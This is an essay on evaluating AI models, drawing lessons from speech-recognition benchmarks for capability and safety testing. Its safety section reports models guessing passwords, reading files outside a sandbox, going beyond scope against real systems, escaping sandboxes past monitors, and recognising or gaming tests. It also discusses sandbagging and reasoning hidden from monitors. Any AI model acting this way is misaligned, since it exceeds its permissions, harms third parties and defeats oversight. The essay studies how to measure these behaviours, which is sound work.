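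A test can also stop being useful while systems still have plenty of room to improve on it. When DARPA replaced Resource Management because its language was artificial, machines still had an error rate of 3.6%, against 0.1% for the one human listener. At each round, organisers should therefore check whether the test still separates the systems and whether a gain on it still predicts a gain on the speech people care about. Writing down the retirement rule before the first round makes it harder for a group that is doing well on the old test to keep it in use. Developers can still run a retired test to check that a new version of their system hasn't broken something.

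EARS had a good way to change tests while keeping results comparable across years. Each year it used new recordings for the public comparison and then as development data, and it measured progress on a fixed set. The *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* required every EARS contractor to run the same system on both sets. Outside participants never received the fixed set. Because the same systems ran on both sets in 2003, Woodland could say that error rates were two to three points higher on the fixed broadcast recordings than on the new ones.

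An organiser who is replacing a test can link the two records in three steps:

1. Run several systems on both tests in the same year, including an old one and at least one that nobody tuned for the old test.
2. Divide each system's error rate on the new test by its rate on the old one. Suppose three systems have error rates of 4%, 5% and 6% on the old test and 12%, 15% and 18% on the new one. The ratio is 3 for all of them.
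3. Use the ratio to compare later results. A system that scores 9% on the new test the following year would be expected to score about 3% on the old one.

If the ratios differ widely, no single conversion is valid. From LibriSpeech to Fair-Speech, for example, the error rate tripled for Qwen3-ASR but rose about eighteenfold for Wav2Vec2. In such cases, the organiser should start a new line on the chart and publish the overlapping results beside it.

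Linking the yearly changes is safer still than linking the scores. Statisticians do this with price indices when the basket of goods changes. Each year, the organiser runs the previous year's best system on the new test and reports how much the new system improves on it. On the fixed EARS set, the error rate fell by 37% in the first year and 23% in the second, which compound to a total fall of about 52%. The same calculation works if each year's comparison uses different recordings, as long as both systems run on the same ones. This method requires someone to keep the old systems working.

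New kinds of material should also stay separate until there are enough results to show their effect. In 2007 the organisers of the meeting tests had recordings of coffee breaks during lectures. They made these a separate set because adding them to the lecture test would have changed it too much from earlier years. The best error rates for plain transcription were similar, at 49.8% on lectures and 48.4% on coffee breaks. But when systems also had to identify who said each word, the rates were 59.3% and 68.4%. Mixing the two sets in proportion to their length would have raised the lecture test's error rate on this second task by nearly two points, with no change in any system.

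## Designing capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, such as repairing a program or answering a specialist's question. Most of the speech researchers' procedure carries over, including publishing the scoring rules first and deciding in advance when to replace the test. The reference transcript is the hardest part to carry over, because general models are asked to write programs, reports and proofs, and most of these tasks have many good answers that share few words.

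### Grading work that has many right answers

Designers of coding tests first dealt with this by running the model's code. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the program as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. A script then runs tests that the model has not seen. Scoring this way is as easy and repeatable as counting word errors, but a change can pass the tests and still be unwanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether project maintainers, who decide what goes into a program, would accept changes that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

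Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, built its FrontierCode benchmark around a maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They listed blocking criteria, which a change must meet to be merged, and lesser ones such as readability. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total. Programs check the criteria they can, and a language model judges the rest. Since a good solution may use different names from the reference solution, another language model adapts the tests, much as a mapping file in speech recognition scoring allows both "I'm" and "I am".

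Each author also tests the grading rules in two ways. The author first imitates a lazy programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution, then writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the rules reject it. Evaluators in any field could do the same. On Switchboard, the second check would have revealed that a correct "I'm" counted as an error.

Some of the rules are still debatable. One task asked for a new function that would print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking criterion because a later edit to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to insist on this rule, but it doesn't matter to someone who just wants the program to work. Reporting correctness and mergeability separately would serve both.

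Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark with more emphasis on unstated requirements. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a neighbouring one, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Even code that maintainers had already merged was a poor reference solution. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged code, and reviewers often found cases that the original had overlooked.

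### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

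Most often, the tests required a detail the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra repairs. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the report given to the model described only one.

Three experts had reviewed every problem before the 2024 release, but careful reading was not enough. The later reviewers knew which problems strong models kept failing. Lebryk and colleagues used a similar clue in speech recognition, looking for mistakes in the reference where four recognisers agreed with one another but not with it.

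The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the test. If nobody could solve them legitimately and the other 418 were sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. A very high score would then be a warning sign, as it is on the uncorrected VoxPopuli references. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled which software version introduced a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted.

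OpenAI then looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. This shows that the models had seen those problems, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. Measuring that would require pairs of models trained with and without the leaked problems, like those Tseng and colleagues built for LibriSpeech.

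OpenAI recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, as a stopgap and privately written tests for the longer term. As in speech recognition, flaws in private tests are harder for outsiders to find. On its benchmark pages, the research group Epoch AI labels the public *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and the private *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info". Outsiders could discover the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read it.

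### Comparing models with people

A human baseline for coding involves the same choices that Microsoft and IBM made differently when they measured human transcribers, starting with how much help people get. METR warns that the models in its study couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would, so it doesn't treat the half of their work that was rejected as evidence of a fundamental limit. Microsoft's transcribers were similarly restricted, because they heard isolated segments of a call. An evaluator can limit people to one attempt too, or let both people and models revise their work after the same comments.

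Graders also need a human baseline. To use invented numbers, suppose maintainers review human changes that their projects once accepted and would now merge only 80% of them. If they would merge 40% of a model's changes, the model has reached half the human rate. This adjustment is similar to scoring one careful transcript against another.

The choice of people for a human baseline may matter more for coding than it did for transcription. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode know their programs far better than any newcomer, so a skilled programmer who is new to the project is a closer match for a model that has just been given it. Cognition's researchers already solve a random sample of the tasks to check that the instructions are clear. Publishing their scores would give a rough human baseline with little extra work, though the researchers helped to build the test.

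Evaluators also need to specify how much time and which tools people get. A transcriber can replay a call a few more times, but a programmer might spend an hour or a week on a task. The evaluator has to say whether people may use AI. A baseline of unaided experts shows how a model compares with human skill, but an employer deciding how to organise work would learn more from a baseline of experts using their usual software.

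### Error bars for models that vary

A general model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so both the choice of tasks and luck within a task affect the score. Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of runs of each. Let T be the variance between tasks in the chance of success, and R the average variance between runs of the same task. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the average score is

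√(T/n + R/(nk))

For pass-or-fail tasks with an overall success rate of 50%, the variance between tasks (T) and the average variance between runs of the same task (R) add up to 0.25. If they are equal, the standard error with 100 tasks is 5.0 percentage points for one run of each task, 3.9 for five runs and 3.5 for an unlimited number. After a few runs of each task, writing new tasks is better than adding more runs, just as recording new speakers is better than recording the same ones for longer.

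The main set of FrontierCode 1.1 has 100 tasks. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company's own model scored 50.0% on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%. All three attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Even so, with five runs each and a correlation of 0.6 between two models' results, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. None of the three would be clearly ahead. (FrontierCode gives partial credit, so this is only a rough guide.)

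Cognition also reports each model at whichever level of reasoning effort scored best. Under the same assumptions, picking the highest-scoring of four equally good levels would add about 1.6 points to a model's score by luck. Choosing the level on separate development tasks would remove this bias.

Tasks from the same source provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems come from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well will tend to do well on all of that project's problems. Resampling whole projects, as speech testers resample whole speakers, would account for this when calculating a confidence interval, though 12 projects are too few to make the interval reliable.

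Speech recognisers also do one job, whereas a developer can test a general model on subjects from law to chemistry and choose which results to publicise. If two equally good models were compared on 40 independent tests, about two tests would show a statistically significant difference by chance, at the usual 5% level. Averaging over more subjects doesn't necessarily help. Oh applied his three checks to MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and found that rankings were about as fragile with all 57 as with seven. They were most fragile among the ten highest-scoring models, where developers are most likely to claim a record.

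### Tools, spending and saturation

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it that January and reported a best score of 8%. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions. On a test of that size, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

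Scores from different dates are comparable only if the testing conditions were the same. Speech testers already had to separate results by computing time. Today's evaluators also have to hold constant the tools, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and the software that connects the model to its task. Epoch AI substantially upgraded that software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and runs 484 of the 500 problems, so its later scores aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones or with other testers'. Spending also matters. Cognition's SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost, so a table of scores at several budgets would be more useful to a buyer than a single record score.

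Results on Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, show how much a test can obscure when scores are near the maximum. The table gives seven models' scores on both an older and a newer version of the test.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
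| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

On the new version, the model that had led on the old one scored less than half as high as the two best models, so the old version was clearly saturated.

SWE-2 also fell from third of eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 to sixth on FrontierCode 2.0, where it scored 23.9%. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new. The benefit of the extra training therefore carried over in full, which suggests that SWE-2 fell because Kimi was weaker on the harder tasks, not because Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to the old version.

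### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Capability evaluations can measure only the abilities that someone thought to test. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed tracking perplexity as well. Speech researchers at IBM devised this measure in the 1970s to compare the difficulty of recognition tasks, so a lower figure meant easier text. OpenAI instead keeps the text fixed and compares models, so a lower figure means a better predictor.

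In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI systems mostly draw on what they learn by predicting a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Under the limits described in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to pass a certain level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to recognise tests more often.

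Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They said OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an agent got out of a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and that the pause had hurt the company competitively. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", but didn't name a first limit, an examiner or a penalty.

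Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system of limits would have to make up for them. Kaplan also stressed that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

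There is good evidence that this omission matters. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because developers would put more effort into other methods.

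Similarly, two of BBN's speech recognition grammars had the same nominal perplexity but very different error rates. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. If a new model is more confident than the old one, its accuracy must also rise enough for it to get a better score. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 words right, and gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Its perplexity is 1.38. A second model gets 94 right but is far more confident, so the two probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. Its perplexity is 1.51, which is worse even though it makes fewer mistakes.

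Perplexity scores from different companies aren't comparable either, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models give a 1,000-word passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −1,000. If one developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.625, and only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. Mansfield and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they counted contractions as one word. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would make the scores comparable, as long as everyone used the same text.

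A limit would also have to be precise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own programs. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the first rate, models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, and at the second about seven weeks. A slight change in the text or in how it is split could move a model across that window. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration itself may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI has admitted it has little held-out text.

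Perplexity is therefore useful for tracking one company's models over time, but it would be a poor limit on its own. Even as one measurement among several, it would need someone outside the companies to run every model on a sealed text that no developer had trained on.

### Who could do NIST's job

In the DARPA speech tests, NIST was neutral because it had no system of its own, and DARPA's funding gave most of the early entrants a strong reason to take part. No organisation has both that neutrality and that financial influence over the developers of general AI models, who pay for their own research and can choose most of their evaluators.

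Government bodies have the best claim to neutrality. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. Both depend largely on developers' cooperation. The European Commission has been able to require access to general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026, but this power does not create a regular test that every developer takes under the same rules.

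METR has come closest to seeing what happens inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know that the published case is incomplete, but they can't check it as they could check a NIST score.

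Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Having several should make it harder for the company to rely on the most agreeable one. Whether outsiders can check the evaluators' work will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

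For public comparisons, Epoch AI is closer to the NIST model, since it runs some tests itself and labels those it considers flawed. Cognition invites every developer to take FrontierCode but also competes on it. A sponsor who wanted tests like DARPA's could pay a neutral body to hold the tasks and run all the models, and could make participation a condition of large government contracts.

### A one-page evaluation plan

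Suppose a water regulator wants to know whether AI models can diagnose faults in small pumping stations. Each model gets a station's manuals and sensor logs, and has to name the fault and write a repair order. Engineers create the faults in a simulator, so they know the cause of each one.

The capability and the numbers are invented. The margins assume that success rates are near 50% and that T and R are equal, as before. They also assume a correlation of 0.6 between two models' results and 0.4 between a model's results and people's. They allow for slight similarities between faults at the same station and for a standard deviation of 10 points in engineers' success rates. At ten hours each, the 600 tasks would take 6,000 hours to write, about as long as the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took.

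| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Target | The model names the right fault and writes a repair order that a duty engineer would approve unchanged. |
| Tasks | 120 stations with five faults each: 400 tasks for the main test, 100 for development and 100 in a fixed set for measuring change. No station appears in two sets. |
| Answer key | Two engineers solve each task before use. The author also tries to pass with a wrong order and to fail with a right one. |
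| Grading | A program checks the fault. A judge model with public weights checks the order against a list of blocking criteria. Engineers grade 100 orders per system without knowing who wrote them, and the judge stays in use only if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. |
| Conditions | Three runs per task, the same tools for all, two hours and $20 per run. The main test costs at most $24,000 per system. A separate ranking allows $200 per run. |
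| People | 30 duty engineers who wrote none of the tasks, 16 tasks each, two people per task, with the same tools and time limit. This covers 240 tasks and takes up to 960 hours. |
| Error bars | About 4 points either side for a difference between two models, and 7 for a model against people. Claim parity only if the whole interval lies within 10 points of the human average. |
| Protection | The examiner runs every system. Each developer may enter three per round, and the examiner publishes every score. Tasks sent to a developer's servers count as exposed, and the examiner checks whether its later models do unusually well on them. |
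| Refresh | Every six months, replace the oldest 100 main tasks with faults at 20 new stations and publish the old ones. Run the previous winner on the new test. Use the fixed set once a year, and only for changes of 8 points or more. |
| Retirement | Replace the test if the interval between first and third place includes zero in two rounds running, if 25 of 50 sampled failures by the best system turn out to be faults in the key or grading, or if working engineers reject more than 10 of 50 passing orders. Retire it after four years in any case, and run the old and new tests side by side for one round. |

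## Designing safety evaluations

A safety evaluation measures whether an AI model does something harmful or deceptive, such as using a password nobody gave it or reporting work it hasn't done. Some evaluations test whether a model can cause harm when told to. Others put the model in a tempting situation and record what it does. Speech recognition testers didn't have to measure either, but four of their practices still apply: sealed tests, fixed scoring rules, separate results for each condition, and testing by someone other than the developer.

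### What carries over from speech

Safety scenarios have to be new to the model, for the same reason that test recordings do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, describes some training exercises that showed the model a login screen without a password and rewarded it for guessing one. To find out how far this behavior had spread, Anthropic built a test from computer environments where the fault had not appeared in training. All its production models tried to guess a login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously in about 20% of runs. Testing only in the faulty environments couldn't have shown that the behavior carried over to others.

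Testers should fix the scoring rules in advance because deception is harder to define than a wrong word. During the same model's training, Anthropic used another Claude model to flag transcripts in which the model reasoned about how its work would be graded. Anthropic didn't count transcripts whose prompts mentioned a grader, so it had to decide whether to include them in the denominator, much as NIST did with "um". It checked that the choice didn't change the order of the results. Testers should also hide the author's name from the grader, because Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

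The rules should also state which result would lead to action. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what number would have reached it. Without a written answer, a developer can treat each new model as a small step from the last and never conclude that one has reached the threshold.

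Developers already commonly report safety results separately for each test condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates single requests from longer conversations and divides both by type of harm. In longer conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. A single average score could have hidden both changes. Anthropic also states that it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

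Developers still do most of the testing, though outside examiners sometimes see things they miss. One of Anthropic's partners gave Fable 5.1 access to a compiler outside its sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials the model used it to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic considered the incident minor. It also wrote that it needed a third party's approval to describe two other observations by outside partners, so outside testing doesn't guarantee that all findings are published.

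### What a clean record can show

Speech recognisers make some errors on almost every test, so testers can estimate the error rate directly. Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a test finds none. If a model fails in a share p of situations, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

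The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of investigations, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

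The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs ten scenarios 30 times each, but the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only ten independent trials rather than 300, and the bound is 26%. Writing new scenarios is therefore better than repeating old ones.

Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If the grader catches only half of them, 300 trials with none detected give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. A search can also miss relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

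More importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a model never fails in the 99% of its uses that resemble the test, but fails in a fifth of the other 1%, which nobody tested. It will pass any number of test trials and still fail 2,000 times in a million uses. In speech recognition, Wav2Vec2's low error rate on audiobooks was a similarly poor guide to its results on Fair-Speech.

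In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access and tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That result is consistent with a failure rate of about 11% to 35% in this exercise. Without internet access, the model could not have reached those people and organisations, however many times AISI ran the test.

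An evaluator should list the conditions that might matter, such as what the model can access, whether its task is possible and who is giving the instructions, and report an upper bound on the failure rate for each one. This requires many trials. If an evaluator divides 300 trials equally among ten conditions and sees no failures, the bound for each condition is still nearly 10%.

### Comparing models with people

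For many kinds of misbehaviour, nobody has measured how often people do the same thing under test conditions, and the comparison may not matter much. Even if a model misused passwords no more often than an office worker, a company running thousands of copies could have an unacceptable number of incidents. A limit set in advance or the previous model's rate is usually a more useful comparison.

Human participants matter when an evaluation is meant to measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which 16 participants worked on a bacteriophage task with Mythos 5.2, and 13 of them said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Both are opinions about how the work would have gone without the model, which nobody observed. A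 second group doing the same task without the model would provide a measured baseline.

### Training against the test

Developers who find bad behaviour try to train it away, which can turn a safety test into a training target. After discovering the password guessing, Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs and added exercises that discourage cheating. If later models guess fewer passwords, they may have learned to respect login screens in general, or only the ones that look like the exercises. Anthropic had also made new tests unlike its training tasks, and Mythos 5.1 cheated on them about 15% of the time. If a future model improves on the old test but not on new ones, it has probably learned only the old test.

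OpenAI built a test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, which is a very large improvement on this test. How well this result generalises depends on whether Astra's training included similar scenarios and on the number of trials, since no failures in 20 trials would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. Testing a different kind of boundary, such as a spending limit, would help show whether the improvement is general.

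A safety score can be too optimistic even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which fails in 1% of situations, and tests each one in 100 independent trials. The chance that at least one version has a perfect record is 99%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the published failure rate will be 0% instead of 1%. The developer can avoid this by running a final test on new scenarios after choosing a version.

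### Models that recognise a test

The largest difference from speech benchmarking is that a speech recogniser doesn't know it is being tested. Some recognisers transcribed audio differently when it sounded like a familiar benchmark, but a general model can read a scenario, notice that it looks artificial and reason about who might be watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A test remains useful if the model recognises it but behaves as usual.

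AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, gives evidence of how common models' awareness of being tested has become. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, also gives this figure. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's own account that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

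A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

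The choice between these measures can greatly affect a safety bound. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials without a failure and counts only those that awareness did not affect. If this excludes 96% of the trials, 12 remain and the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%. If it excludes 43%, 171 remain and the bound is 1.7%. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages excluded come from different tests and the remaining trials may not be typical.

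A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet. A model that believes a target is fictional has less reason to hold back. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), from the technology news site XenoSpectrum, reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in AISI's scenario because of improved training or because of awareness of being evaluated.

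Evaluators have several ways to investigate this:

1. **Vary the clues.** Run each scenario in two versions that differ only in details that might suggest a test, such as made-up company names, and compare the failure rates in pairs. If suspicion doesn't differ between the versions, the experiment can't measure its effect.
2. **Change the model's internal activity.** Lebryk and colleagues removed a pattern that benchmark audio produced inside three speech recognisers. An evaluator could try the same with a pattern linked to suspicion, and remove an unrelated pattern as a control, since any such change might damage the model.
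3. **Compare tests with real use.** Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of its internal completions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the failure rate in a test designed to tempt the model, so evaluators should match the tasks and the access first.

More realistic tests might also arouse less suspicion, but they can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave its agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access and set up monitoring during each run.

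Counting only the times a model writes that it suspects a test will probably miss some of its suspicions. GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of testing than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer, an AI news publication, notes that the true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this awareness undercut its tests of the model. AISI also found that, without written working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can reason this much without writing could also conceal that it has recognised a test.

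### Worse work without saying so

A speech recogniser applies its full ability to every recording. A general model could do worse on work it objects to without disclosing this. In a hypothetical evaluation, a model completes 20% of a set of coding tasks described as safety research and 30% of a matched set described as research to make models more capable.

If the model gives no warning, an evaluator who runs only the safety version will see a score of 20% and probably conclude that the tasks were too hard. An open refusal would be easier to interpret because it would show that the score didn't measure ability.

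Matched tasks, like the sentences that DARPA had people both dictate and read aloud in 1992, are a good way to test whether a task's description affects a model's score. Each model should get the two descriptions in random order and in separate sessions, with identical code, tools and grading. Adding a neutral description would help show whether one description lowers the score or the other raises it.

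The design can't detect a model that holds back equally under every description. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring only if the model tried. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting such "sandbagging". Evaluators can check a detection method similarly, by training some models to underperform on purpose and mixing them with normal ones. If the method can't distinguish the two groups, its results shouldn't reassure anyone about a model whose effort is unknown. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that learned to hold back by itself may do so differently.

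### Wording a safety result

Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 show how a claim can go beyond what was tested. According to Pogorelec, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The SecurityWeek headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), left out the test conditions, although the article's summary specified that the result came from controlled tests. The table lists some stronger claims that a reader might infer from these numbers.

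| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 stays inside its sandbox | It didn't in 3.1% of scenarios. |
| Mythos 5.2 breaks out 3.1% of the time | The rate comes from a weakened sandbox, not from ordinary use. |
| Mythos 5.2 is 12 times safer than Mythos 5 | The ratio describes one behaviour in one set of scenarios. |
| Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5 | The gap is 0.2 points, and confirming one that small would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model. |

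A more accurate version would be: "In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, about as often as Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and much less often than Mythos 5 (39%). It was more likely than other recent Claude models to say that it suspected a test, so its behaviour in real use may differ." It should also give the number of scenarios and a confidence interval. As with claims of human parity, the reader needs to know which version the developer tested, in what situations, and what it was compared with.

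A month later, AISI reported on a test in which it told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards got out undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, though it could have produced the opposite headline, because Anthropic measured the model's tendency to go outside the sandbox and AISI measured its ability to do so when told to.

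The 45% also needs a stated denominator, because AISI left out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% is more relevant to someone worried about a user who gets past the refusals, while the 16% measures how often the instruction succeeded in this test. Giving both figures with the refusal rate prevents readers from comparing one model's share of attempts with another's share of all runs.

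### Whether to publish the tests

Publishing a safety test lets outsiders look for faulty scenarios and unfair grading, as they did with speech references and coding tasks. They can also run the same test on models from different companies. Insiders can catch errors too. One comparison in the Fable 5.1 report changed during drafting after someone found a bug in an evaluation, according to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft. But readers who see only a final percentage can't look for such a bug.

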